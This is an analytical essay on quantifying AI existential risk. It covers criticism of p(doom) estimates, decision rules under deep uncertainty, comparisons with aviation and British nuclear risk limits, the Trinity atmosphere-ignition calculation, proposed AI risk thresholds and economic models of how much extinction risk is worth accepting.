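Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, made a less technical complaint about Hubinger's September 2026 post. He argued that most people who hear "10%" from the head of alignment science at Anthropic will assume that it is an expert estimate based on evidence. Epidemiologists who gave figures during the Covid pandemic could draw on earlier outbreaks and well-tested biological mechanisms. Hubinger had neither, and Gold thought he could have warned people without a number. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, called the figure "a hunch with a percent sign", backed by the speaker's reputation and not by data. She also gave its deadline as 2030, although Hubinger had said "within the next decade", so even a careful critic can misreport the terms of such an estimate.

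Wright (2026), in *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science*, pointed out that Hubinger once put his "chance of existential risk from AI" at around 80 percent. The two figures do not contradict each other, since the older one covers more than extinction and, as Wright quotes it, has no deadline. But readers who saw only one figure would get very different ideas of what Hubinger believes, depending on which one they saw. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argued that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on it. Even if that is true, it is no reason to dismiss the superforecasters, most of whom do not work in the industry and whose estimates were lower but not zero.

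Some people who use these numbers accept part of the complaint. One is Valentine (2026), who wrote *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"* on LessWrong, a forum where people have traded such estimates for years. He says that "20 percent" means something like "unlikely but far from impossible" to its regular users. The public takes it to mean more, because most of the probabilities people meet, such as rain forecasts and surgery odds, come from an established procedure. If a financial adviser told a client that the chance of ruin was 0.05 percent and later admitted to guessing, the client would be angry even if the guess was sincere. Valentine's best suggestion is to say first that no good model exists and then give the number, though he expects people to quote the number alone. Hinton gave a number with a similar caveat in a BBC interview that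 Harford describes. He called 10 percent "not unreasonable" and added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate.

A disclaimer would answer the complaint that these estimates mislead listeners, but it would not satisfy Narayanan and Kapoor, because a government can't justify a restriction with a number just because the forecaster admits the number is uncertain.

### Acting on a guess

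Governments act on judgements this uncertain. In spring 2011, American intelligence analysts and officials debated whether Osama bin Laden was living in Abbottabad, Pakistan, and their estimates of the probability ranged from 30 or 40 percent to 95 percent. President Obama found the discussion confusing, but he ordered the raid. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* that officials can always condense such a range into a single number, which is clearer and logically equivalent. They think statements of confidence are most useful when they indicate how far new information might shift the estimate.

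The precedent is weaker than it looks because the raid settled the question within hours, whereas nobody will ever check an extinction estimate and learn from the result. Officials do rely on such judgements, but that doesn't mean they make them well. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, notes that political psychologists often describe national security officials as overconfident, while other scholars think that professional culture makes them too timid.

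*In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, defends numerical probabilities as more precise than words. A space agency might act differently on a 5 percent chance of reaching Mars than on a 25 percent chance, but "unlikely" describes both. In Alexander's view, giving a probability makes no claim about how much the speaker knows. He thinks people should say 50 percent both for a coin they know to be fair and for an unfamiliar device whose two outcomes they cannot tell apart. Anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports an estimate can ask. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with him that unique events can have probabilities, but they object that the evidence behind estimates of AI catastrophe is very poor.

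*Analytic Confidence* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) divides that question into how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable opinions range, and how much an estimate would respond to new information. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI estimates do badly on evidence and on range. The estimates probably do badly on responsiveness too, since even the best test questions from the 2023 project would have closed little of the gap between the two sides. Responsiveness matters for policy because waiting for more evidence is only worthwhile if the evidence would change somebody's mind.

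The defenders' best reply is that a government that refuses to use a number still has to judge the risk. If it leaves AI companies alone, it is acting as though the danger is small or regulation would not help. Narayanan and Kapoor make a probability judgement too when they write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. They also mention Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15 percent. They thought this was about a thousand times too high for the label, which implies a limit of roughly 0.015 percent for an optimist. They could answer that anybody may hold rough opinions and that only people who want to restrict others must defend theirs in public. The dispute would then be about who has to justify what, which the quality of the forecasts cannot settle.

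A wide range of estimates can also be useful. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) wrote after a workshop with 22 experts, recommends that analysts build several models of the same risk, as climate scientists do. Where the models' results differ, analysts learn which assumption is responsible. Two models might give very different figures for the damage and still rank the same safeguards in the same order. This works when analysts can inspect the parts of each model. If one person estimates the risk at 1 percent and another at 50 percent, and neither explains why, an official learns only that they disagree.

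### Choosing a policy without an agreed probability

Economists and planners use the term "deep uncertainty" for cases where people cannot agree on the probabilities or on a model that would produce them. Decision rules exist for such cases, but different rules can lead to opposite policies.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a catastrophe would cost 1,000 units. A safeguard costs 1 unit and removes a fifth of the risk, while a pause in AI development costs 50 units and removes four fifths. The table shows each policy's expected cost, which is the cost of the policy itself plus 1,000 times the remaining probability of catastrophe.

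| Risk with no action | No action | Cheap safeguard | Costly pause | Lowest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 1.1 | 50 | No action |
| 1% | 10 | 9 | 52 | Safeguard |
| 10% | 100 | 81 | 70 | Pause |
| 50% | 500 | 401 | 150 | Pause |

The safeguard is worth adopting once the risk is above 0.5 percent, and the pause becomes better than the safeguard at about 8 percent. A government can therefore choose without a precise estimate if it knows where the risk falls relative to these two thresholds, but forecasters disagree about that.

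One rule is to take the simple mean of the four estimates, which is about 15 percent and favours the pause. The 50 percent estimate supplies more than four fifths of that mean, so the decision depends on whether it deserves equal weight with the others. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean of odds, which is found by converting the estimates into odds, multiplying them and taking the root. For these four figures it gives 1.8 percent and favours the safeguard. Bates argues in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that means mislead when uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. In the discussion under *Dissolving AI Risk*, one participant saw sound reasons to use the geometric mean of odds by default but also a reasonable case for the simple mean.

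The choice between the arithmetic and geometric mean depends on how one interprets the estimates. If they come from rival theories about the danger, each equally likely to be right, the arithmetic mean is correct because the expected loss is proportional to the probability. The geometric mean is easier to defend if the estimates are rough readings of a single quantity by people with much the same evidence.

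Another rule is to prepare for the worst plausible value. If that value is 50 percent, or even 10 percent, the rule favors a pause, but if nothing above 8 percent is plausible, it favors the safeguard. The result depends on which estimates count as plausible, so one very pessimistic forecaster could determine the policy. Jackson and colleagues think high-end estimates may suit enforcing risk thresholds, while lower or merely directional ones may be enough to rank safeguards. They also warn that existing models cover only some of the ways things could go wrong, so many of them produce estimates closer to a minimum. Anyone who uses the worst-case rule should also apply it to the pause, which might have dangers of its own.

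Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that suit a range of estimates and that help even if the risk is negligible. The cheap safeguard nearly qualifies, since it never costs more than 1 unit extra and can save 99. If the risk is 0.01 percent, it is a small waste unless it also does some good apart from AI. Benthall (2026) gives an example in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*. People who fear that AI will help someone design a deadly virus should want stronger public health institutions, which would be useful whoever designed the virus. If those other benefits are worth more than 1 unit, the safeguard is better than doing nothing at every level of risk.

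But a policy that is worthwhile if the risk is 1 percent may be far too weak if it is 50 percent. Aryeh Englander raised this in a comment on the essay at AI Snake Oil, asking whether policies should also be helpful on balance if the risk is high. A stricter version of the rule accounts for this by minimising regret, meaning how much worse a policy turns out than the best policy would have. In the table, the pause's greatest regret is about 50 units, if the risk turns out to be tiny. The greatest regret is 251 for the safeguard and 350 for doing nothing, both at a risk of 50 percent. Across the whole range, the rule therefore favours the pause, which is the kind of measure that Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reject. If 10 percent is the highest credible estimate, the rule favours the safeguard.

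All these results assume that the pause works. If it removed only a tenth of the risk, the safeguard would do better in every row. Even an accurate estimate of the chance of catastrophe doesn't show how much of the risk a pause would remove. Harford describes planners at a mainframe manufacturer who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but did not think seriously about whether it would be met by mainframes or by laptops and game consoles. Similarly, a government that knew the risk was 10 percent would still not know whether to guard against people who misuse AI or against AI that escapes control.

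### Pascal's mugging

Anyone who multiplies probabilities by losses faces an objection that philosophers call Pascal's mugging. An unarmed stranger asks a passer-by for her wallet and promises to bring her a fortune tomorrow. She doesn't believe him, so he promises a bigger one. If she goes by expected value alone and thinks there is any fixed chance above zero that he will keep his word, she will hand over her wallet once the promise is large enough, although he has offered no evidence. The name comes from Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of God's existence makes belief rational because the reward is infinite. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same pattern in arguments that count everyone who might ever live, including simulated people, among the victims of extinction.

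The mathematician Timothy Gowers calculates in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that cutting the probability of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would save more than eight million lives in expectation, counting only people alive today. By the same arithmetic, a 1 percent risk amounts to about 80 million expected deaths and a 10 percent risk to about 800 million. These numbers are serious even without counting future generations, and nobody thinks householders are falling for Pascal's mugging when they insure against fires that are less than 1 percent likely in any one year.

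If the probability of catastrophe is one in a billion, the expected loss is about eight lives. Making that a global priority requires counting future people. If there could be ten million billion of them, the expected loss rises to ten million lives, but that figure depends almost entirely on the assumed population. When a probability is this small, there also tend to be similarly small probabilities that favor the opposite policy. A pause might prevent an invention that would have saved humanity from something else, for example, and no one can say which probability is larger.

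However, this defence is only available to someone who has good reason to believe the 1 percent. The public's estimates of extinction risk changed enormously with the answer format, and a large estimate that depends so heavily on format is no more trustworthy than a small one. Narayanan and Kapoor have this worry about estimates in the 1 percent range. With billions of lives at stake, even a 1 percent risk would justify measures as drastic as stopping AI development, so they insist that somebody show where the figure comes from. Their objection here is to the evidence for the estimate, not its size. A one-in-a-million estimate for an asteroid impact can be sound even if a 10 percent estimate for AI is worthless.

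### Opposite conclusions from the same ignorance

Safety advocates who want to prohibit superintelligence can accept nearly everything Narayanan and Kapoor say about the probability estimates. These advocates conclude that if nobody can tell whether the risk of catastrophe is 0.01 or 50 percent, nobody should take it. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from the same uncertainty that governments should not use the risk to justify restricting AI development. Both conclusions need a further premise besides the uncertainty of the forecasts.

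Narayanan and Kapoor start from the premise that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. On this view, only the people who call for restrictions have to justify their estimates, so Narayanan and Kapoor examine why forecasters might exaggerate the risk but not why they might understate it. But people outside the AI companies could also reasonably reject the belief that superintelligence will be safe, and they would bear the risk if it is not. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore also need to show that restrictions would not make people safer. They assert this, but in the essay on probabilities they leave the argument for a later essay.

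Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) endorsed the precautionary principle in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* and wanted institutions that could respond to new risks as people learn about them. They wrote that industry leaders who believe existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone should shut down their data centres at once, though they did not think most industry leaders believed this.

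The opposing premise is that extinction and permanent disempowerment are irreversible, so ignorance should count against whoever wants to take the chance. Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) argues that preventing extinction comes first because all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity dies out. This premise is also not enough on its own. Its defenders have to believe that going without superintelligence, or trying to enforce a ban on it, carries no comparable danger. They also need some reason to take this threat more seriously than an alien invasion, which nobody has ruled out either. Even without a precise estimate, they have to judge that the risk is well above one in a billion.

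## The risk limits of other industries, applied to AI

One in a billion per hour of flight is also the limit American regulators use for the chance of a catastrophic failure in an airliner. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants have used explicit limits for decades, so their numbers offer a way to judge whether a 10 percent chance of extinction is high by the standards of other industries.

A risk threshold has to specify a harm, a probability, a period and the people exposed. Without a period, "one in a million" sets no limit, since one in a million per hour comes to almost 1 percent a year for somebody exposed around the clock. It also matters how many kinds of accident the limit covers. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of American rocket launches. Regulators once set a limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers: explosive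 debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these with one limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three together, which allows about the same total risk even though the number is more than three times as high.

Regulators also differ over whom to count. American nuclear rules cover individuals within one mile of a plant and the population within 50 miles. When British regulators estimate the deaths from a severe nuclear accident, they count only those in the United Kingdom over 100 years. An AI system can do harm anywhere, so Koessler and colleagues think a threshold for AI may need to cover the whole world.

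### One in a billion per flight-hour

The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for aircraft makers, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), sets stricter limits for failures that would do more harm to the people on board. A failure that might injure passengers should happen no more than about once in 100,000 flight-hours, and one that might kill a few people no more than about once in 10 million. A catastrophic failure, which would cause multiple deaths and usually destroy the aircraft, should happen no more than about once in a billion flight-hours. At that rate, nobody expects the failure to happen even once in the working life of all the aircraft of that type.

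The figure comes from accident statistics. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, aircraft systems accounted for about a tenth of accidents, or four in every 10 million flight-hours, and the target for all systems together became less than one per 10 million flight-hours. A typical large aircraft was assumed to have 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident. Dividing one in 10 million by 100 gives a limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for each condition.

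The limit therefore applies to each failure condition, not to the aircraft as a whole. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) restates it as one catastrophic event per 114,155 plane-years, which is a billion hours divided by the 8,760 hours in a year. That figure is correct for one failure condition on an aircraft that flies continuously. With 100 such conditions, the aircraft could have a catastrophic failure about every 1,140 years, not counting pilot error and other causes unrelated to its systems.

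To get an aircraft approved, designers must do more than meet the numerical risk limit. They must also assume that any single part can fail, however unlikely, and show that its failure would not be catastrophic. The FAA generally considers a calculation alone insufficient, because its methods and data are uncertain, and expects engineering judgement as well.

### Britain's nuclear limits

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) sorts risks into three bands. ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014), which it last revised in 2020, gives these boundaries for accidents at a nuclear site:

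| Harm | Unacceptable above | Broadly acceptable below |
|---|---|---|
| Death of any one person off the site | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in a million a year |
| 100 or more deaths, immediate or eventual | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 10 million a year |

In the middle band, an operator may run the plant but must cut the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. It can refuse a further safety measure only if the cost would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. For example, an ordinary cost-benefit test would reject a £2 million filter that prevents harm valued at £1 million, but the operator may still have to install it. The operator must also prove that it has done enough. The UK government's *Principles and guidelines for the spaceflight regulator in assessing ALARP*, which applies the same bands to rocket launches, accepts a risk in the middle band only if the applicant clearly demonstrates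 that doing more is not reasonably practicable.

Neither line is a simple legal limit. The duty to reduce risk applies at every level, even below the lower line, where inspectors stop pressing for improvements. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft, keeps the numbers but renames the lower line the "regulatory focus level" to make this clearer. Under the draft, an old plant above the upper line may keep running for a while if its operator shows that nothing practicable would reduce the risk soon and has a plan to reduce it later. Otherwise, inspectors should consider shutting it down.

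The limits for 100 deaths are ten times as strict as those for a single death because a limit on individual risk ignores how many people die together. If one plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing its only neighbour, and another has the same chance of killing all 10,000 of its neighbours at once, each neighbour faces the same risk, but the second plant could kill a whole town. ONR also uses the death toll as a rough stand-in for other damage, such as contaminated land and clean-up costs, which tends to grow with the size of the accident. ONR's upper figure for 100 deaths follows a public inquiry into the Hinkley Point C power station, which concluded in 1990 that an accident killing one hundred to several hundred people should not happen more than once in 100,000 years.

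Other regulators have chosen very different figures. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable annual probability ranges from 1 in a million, the British figure for transporting dangerous substances, to 1 in 100 billion, the Swiss figure for fixed installations and tunnels. The first is 100,000 times the second. Anyone who says that AI should meet "the standards of other industries" therefore has to specify the industry and country.

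### The AI estimates by the same measure

Hubinger's 10 percent over ten years is equivalent to a steady risk of about 1.05 percent a year (0.9895^10 ≈ 0.90). This is about 100 times the level above which ONR calls a risk to one person unacceptable, and about 10,000 times the level below which it calls the risk broadly acceptable. The comparison with individual risk is fair in that everyone alive would face the same chance of death in an extinction, but it doesn't account for the number of people who would die.

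The next table therefore adds the limit for 100 or more deaths. It uses ONR's upper limits and spreads each estimate evenly over the period it covers.

| Estimate | Risk per year | Compared with the limit for one person's death | Compared with the limit for 100 or more deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger: extinction, 10% in ten years | 1.05% | 105 times | 1,050 times |
| Christiano: irreversible loss of control, 15% in three years | 5.3% | 530 times | 5,300 times |
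| AI experts in the 2022 tournament: fewer than 5,000 people left, 3% by 2100 | 0.039% | 4 times | 39 times |
| Superforecasters in the same tournament: same outcome, 0.38% by 2100 | 0.005% | half | 5 times |

Even the superforecasters put the average risk this century above what ONR would tolerate for an accident that kills 100 people, but they expected nearly all of that risk to come after 2030. They put the total risk up to 2030 at one in a million, or about 1 in 8 million a year, which ONR would call broadly acceptable as a risk to an individual. On these figures, AI companies would have been within the nuclear limits in 2022 and would exceed them some decades later. The estimate for the early years is probably the least reliable, because superforecasters badly underestimated how fast AI would improve.

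ONR's limits apply to a single site, whereas these estimates cover every AI company in the world. If ten companies shared Hubinger's risk equally, each would account for about 0.1 percent a year. That is still 10 times the upper limit for one person's death and 100 times the limit for 100 deaths. To meet the limit for 100 deaths, the industry as a whole would need a ten-year risk below 0.01 percent.

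Nobody has worked out how much stricter the limit should be for eight billion deaths. If it kept falling in proportion to the death toll, from 1 in 100,000 a year for 100 deaths, it would reach about one in eight trillion a year, or one extinction in several hundred times the age of the universe. No engineer could show that a machine met such a limit, and the risk from asteroids alone exceeds it. The limit therefore has to stop falling at some point, but that doesn't justify a looser limit for extinction than for 100 deaths.

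### Whether the comparison is fair

To estimate the risk from a reactor, engineers start with the ways it could fail. Fault trees trace an accident back to the failures that would have to coincide, and event trees follow each failure forward to its consequences. Severe accidents are too rare to estimate their frequency by counting, so the final figure comes from a model. Operating records and experiments still provide evidence for many parts of that model, such as how often a certain kind of pump breaks down. Carlsmith had no comparable record for his estimate of a 40 percent chance that power-seeking AI would go on to disempower humanity.

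Regulators treat even their better numbers as approximate. ONR warns its inspectors against arguing over small refinements that move an estimate across a limit, because they do not make an unsafe plant safe. A hundredfold excess is no small refinement, but AI estimates differ from one another by more than that. Whether AI exceeds the nuclear limits therefore depends on whose estimate one uses, and comparing the two industries cannot establish that Hubinger's is right. The comparison does show that people who believe the risk is around 10 percent are willing to work under odds that would close a nuclear plant. Company employees who give such figures have the greatest need to answer this point.

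Nobody can yet measure the risk from AI, but regulators of other industries generally set safety requirements even for risks they can't measure. When a hazard is very large or knowledge of the risk is very uncertain, ONR may focus on the hazard itself, meaning the harm something could do, however unlikely. For accidents that could release large amounts of radioactivity, the ONR draft expects operators to show that the accident is physically impossible, or extremely unlikely "with a high degree of confidence". The FAA found that nobody could calculate the probability of the many situations in which aircraft passengers might need escape slides and emergency lighting, so it exempted this equipment from the numerical limits and required particular design features or reliability tests instead.

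None of the regulators in these cases took a missing number to mean that the risk was negligible. British law requires a licence for any nuclear installation, and the licence requires an adequate safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the plant is safe enough. An operator that cannot make that case cannot run the plant. This supports the safety advocates who want AI companies to carry the burden of proof.

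But nuclear regulators had two advantages that AI regulators lack. They knew the hazard was real because they could measure the radioactive material in a reactor, while people still dispute whether superintelligence would be dangerous or whether anyone will build it. They also knew of design features that made reactors safer. AI regulators don't yet know which features they could require in place of a risk limit for superintelligence.

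### The bomb and the atmosphere

Scientists once considered, before a test, whether their work might destroy the world. In the early 1940s Edward Teller, a physicist on the American atomic bomb project, suggested that the heat of a bomb might cause nitrogen nuclei in the air to fuse, releasing energy that might set off more fusion until the whole atmosphere burned. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, travelled to Michigan to discuss the danger with Arthur Compton, one of the project's senior scientists. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* dates the trip to July 1943, but Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* has Oppenheimer already considering the danger by 1942.

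The physicists compared the energy the air would gain from fusion with the energy it would lose by radiation as it heated up. A fire could spread only if the air gained energy faster than it lost it. Where Teller and his colleagues Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin were unsure of a quantity, they chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger. They concluded that there was no danger, even if a bomb was much hotter than anyone expected. An official history of the project, written in 1947, describes a reasonable margin of safety at any temperature. The three physicists' report, LA-602, stayed secret until 1973.

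The figure usually attached to this story, "three in a million", comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. She reported that Compton had decided to go ahead only if calculations put the chance of destroying the world below that figure. If her report is accurate, he set a threshold for extinction risk, and Hubinger's 10 percent is about 33,000 times as high.

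The evidence that Compton set any such limit is poor. Many of the quotations in Buck's article repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, so Nautilus doubts how much of her interview took place. Later writers also changed the figure. *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, by the science journalist Horgan, gives it as slightly less than one in three million in an addendum to an interview with the physicist Hans Bethe. That is about a ninth of Buck's number, and Horgan presents it as the calculated odds, not as a limit.

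Bethe, who headed the theory division at Los Alamos, rejected the idea of putting a probability on a bomb igniting the air. When a magazine article revived Buck's story in 1975, he replied that there was "no chance whatever" of it, as Horgan recounts in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*. He also said that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities". He had been less absolute soon after the war, when he told a Senate committee that it "seems extremely unlikely", as Time reported. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Bethe (1946) called public concern about such a chain reaction "very well taken" and worth examining in great detail.

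So "three in a million" is weak evidence that scientists once agreed on an acceptable risk of extinction. The calculation is a better precedent, because people who feared a catastrophe used well-tested physics to show that it could not happen, and left a margin for what they did not know. An outsider who worried about a mistake could have asked another physicist to check the work. AI researchers have no similarly well-tested theory of superintelligence.

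### Proposals for AI thresholds

Koessler and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, accept that nobody can estimate AI risk reliably enough to decide what a company may do by comparing the estimate with a risk threshold. They propose using the risk threshold to set a capability threshold instead. Suppose a company decides that its model may add no more than 0.01 percentage points a year to the chance of a biological attack that kills thousands of people. Analysts would map the steps from the model's abilities to such an attack and look for the level of ability at which the added risk would exceed that limit without further safeguards. That level would become the capability threshold, and staff could test each new model against it, which is much easier than estimating deaths.

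The main attraction of setting a risk limit in advance is that the company can't then call whatever risk it finds acceptable. But the limit also gives it a reason to produce a low estimate, and because the estimates depend so much on judgement, it could do this without obviously cheating. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the figures or require outside assessors. A company could also have different people estimate each step of a scenario, so that nobody can easily steer the total. Koessler and colleagues still want risk thresholds to inform decisions rather than determine them, at least until the estimates improve.

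Koessler and colleagues do not propose a numerical risk limit for AI. They doubt that regulators can copy limits from other industries, as those elsewhere have mostly done, because AI's benefits may be unlike those of any other industry. They also note that it is hard to decide what to compare a new model with. If each company counts only the risk its model adds to that from rivals' expected models, each could behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

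Campos and colleagues, most of them at SaferAI, a French organisation that rates AI companies' safety practices, propose a firmer rule, under which developers would commit never to exceed a maximum risk, expressed as probability times severity per year. If nobody can quantify the severity, a developer could instead limit the probability of a specified event. Their example is a chance of no more than 10 percent a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The example only illustrates the form of such a limit, but a developer that adopted it would be accepting up to a 65 percent chance of at least one such event within ten years.

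Developers would then turn the limit into pairs of measurements. In each pair, one measures how dangerous the model is, such as its score on a set of hacking tasks, and the other measures how well the safeguards work, such as the share of harmful requests they block. Once the hacking score passes a certain point, the safeguards must reach a matching standard. For a given limit, a more capable model needs better safeguards, and if none exist, the developer has to restrict the model's abilities. Campos and colleagues think this situation is common, because developers have few effective protections against the most serious harms.

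Both proposals are weakest at the step from a test score to a probability of harm. Campos and colleagues would ask experts, for example, which hacking tasks a model must master to raise a criminal group's chance of success by 10 percentage points. The answers would still be judgements, but about one narrow step, and evidence from real attacks could correct them. For loss of control over superintelligence, there are no comparable incidents to learn from and no agreed measure of how well the safeguards would work. The proposals are therefore more useful for limiting near-term misuse of AI than for deciding whether anyone should build superintelligence. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) still lists setting risk criteria and deciding which risks to accept as unresolved problems.

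### Who sets the limit

Both groups of researchers think regulators should ultimately choose the limits. Campos and colleagues add that until regulators do, a developer that departs significantly from the norms of other industries should have to justify it. If Hubinger's estimate is right, Anthropic and its rivals would have to justify a risk at least a hundred times higher than British nuclear practice allows.

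AI companies commonly cite competition as the explanation, but Khlaaf and Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, do not accept it. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), they argue that talk of an arms race with China has led people to accept lower safety standards for AI, especially in military systems. Their counterexample is Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the wartime bomb project and later helped found the analysis of nuclear risk. Starr worked during a real arms race with the Soviet Union but still recommended that nuclear power expose a person to no more than about a 1 in 10,000 risk of death per year, roughly the risk that people accept in ordinary life. ONR's upper limit for an individual is the same.

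Starr also thought that in a democracy, technical experts should estimate the risk and leave others to decide whether to accept it. By that standard, AI companies should not choose their own risk tolerance. Khlaaf and Myers West extend the criticism to safety researchers who stress extinction, a risk the two consider speculative. In their view, these researchers use terms like "safety case" too loosely and distract attention from systems that are already too unreliable for their proposed uses.

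Their argument is strongest for AI in weapons and critical infrastructure, where limits already exist and exempting AI from them lowers a standard. It fits extinction less well, because no regulator had set a limit on that risk from AI. Starr's example shows that a country can compete in a dangerous technology and still limit the risk to its own citizens. However, he was setting limits for power stations, and holding reactors to a strict standard did not make a government fall behind in nuclear weapons. AI companies say they face a harder choice, because the models they sell are also the ones they are racing to improve.

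## How much risk a cost-benefit calculation would accept

Britain's nuclear regulator sets the same upper limit on risk however much good a plant would do. Economists include the benefits, so the risk they would accept from superintelligence depends on how much better life would be if it went well.

The simplest version needs three values. Set extinction at 0 and the present course, on which nobody builds superintelligence, at 1, and call the value of success V. If the probability of catastrophe is p, building superintelligence has an expected value of (1 − p) × V. This is more than 1 when

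p < (V − 1)/V

If success would make the future 25 percent better, V is 1.25 and the highest acceptable risk is 0.25/1.25, or 20 percent. If it would make the future 2 percent better, the highest acceptable risk is 0.02/1.02, or just under 2 percent. Someone who shares Hubinger's estimate of 10 percent would have to expect an improvement of at least 11 percent to find the risk acceptable.

The formula assumes that every catastrophe is as bad as extinction. If the catastrophe were permanent disempowerment instead, and people's lives were half as good as on the present course, the limit for a V of 1.25 would rise to 33 percent. If their lives were bad enough to give the outcome a value of −1, the limit would fall to 11 percent.

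V measures wellbeing, which rises more slowly than income, so doubling everyone's income would not make V equal to 2. Economists disagree mostly about how large V could be.

### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) starts with an AI that makes consumption per person grow by 10 percent a year, five times the usual American rate, but might kill everyone in any year that people use it. Society chooses how long to run the AI, and consumption then stays at the level it has reached.

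Jones compares the gain with the danger by expressing the value of life in terms of consumption. American estimates of the value of a 40-year-old's life are about $10 million. Spread over 40 remaining years, that is $250,000 a year, or about six times the average person's annual consumption of $40,000. If the AI carries a 1 percent annual risk of extinction, running it for another year brings an expected loss of 6 percent of consumption and a gain of 10 percent, so it is worth doing. At a 2 percent risk, the expected loss is 12 percent, and society should switch the AI off at once.

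If the risk is 1 percent, society should still stop eventually, because as people get richer, extra consumption does less for them and they have more to lose by dying. It should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. How soon that happens depends on γ, the number economists use to describe how fast extra consumption loses value. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, without limit, but when γ is above 1, wellbeing approaches a ceiling.

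| γ | Years of running the AI | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

Jones admits that he made up the annual risks of 1 and 2 percent, and his second model doesn't use them. In this model, society takes a single gamble, and Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking by using the break-even formula with V derived from economic assumptions. He assumes that without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and people live for 100 years on average. With AI, either growth rises to 10 percent or consumption immediately becomes infinite, and the average lifespan may also double.

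| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2, infinite consumption justifies only a slightly higher risk than 10 percent growth does. With that γ, the average American's wellbeing is 6 and the maximum is 7 on Jones's scale, where death is 0. Ordinary growth would take people much of the way to that maximum anyway, so infinite wealth makes V only about 1.08.

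Longer lives make much more difference because the ceiling applies to wellbeing in each year, not to the number of years. A second century of life is worth as much as the first, apart from the lower weight Jones gives to later years. Once γ is 2 or more, the case for accepting a 25 or 30 percent risk therefore depends on medical advances, not wealth. It also assumes that people could not get those advances more safely. If ordinary research or weaker AI would double lifespans anyway, the 29 percent limit in the table would fall to about 4 percent.

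Jones finds a γ of 1 or less unappealing because it implies that society should accept any risk short of certain annihilation in exchange for infinite consumption. Much of the economic literature uses values above 1.

### A planner who accepts almost no risk

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) imagine a benevolent planner who decides on behalf of humanity. Under human control, the economy grows by 1.75 percent a year. If AI takes over the main decisions, it might grow by 30 percent a year, because slow human decision-makers would no longer hold it back. But if the AI's goals conflict with human flourishing, everyone dies immediately.

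With a γ of 1.5 and a discount rate of 3 percent, meaning each year counts for about 3 percent less than the one before, the planner would accept a risk of at most 0.28 percent. The limit is 45 percent if γ is 1 and about 0.001 percent if γ is 2.

Growiec and Prettner also ask how soon the planner would accept certain extinction. With a γ of 1.5, the planner would accept it no sooner than 196 years after the AI takes over. At a 3 percent discount rate, everything after that date counts for only 0.28 percent of the total, which is why the two answers match. With a γ of 1, the planner would accept certain extinction after 42 years of rapid growth. Anyone who finds that monstrous has a reason to reject either the discount rate or the assumption that wealth can raise wellbeing without limit.

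The 0.28 percent limit is far below anything in Jones's tables, mainly because of where Growiec and Prettner set the zero point of wellbeing. Jones chose his scale so that a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption. Growiec and Prettner set wellbeing to zero at the minimum consumption needed to survive. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum and already have 99.5 percent of the highest possible wellbeing. A year of life is then worth about 430 times a year's consumption, which would be $17 million for Jones's average American.

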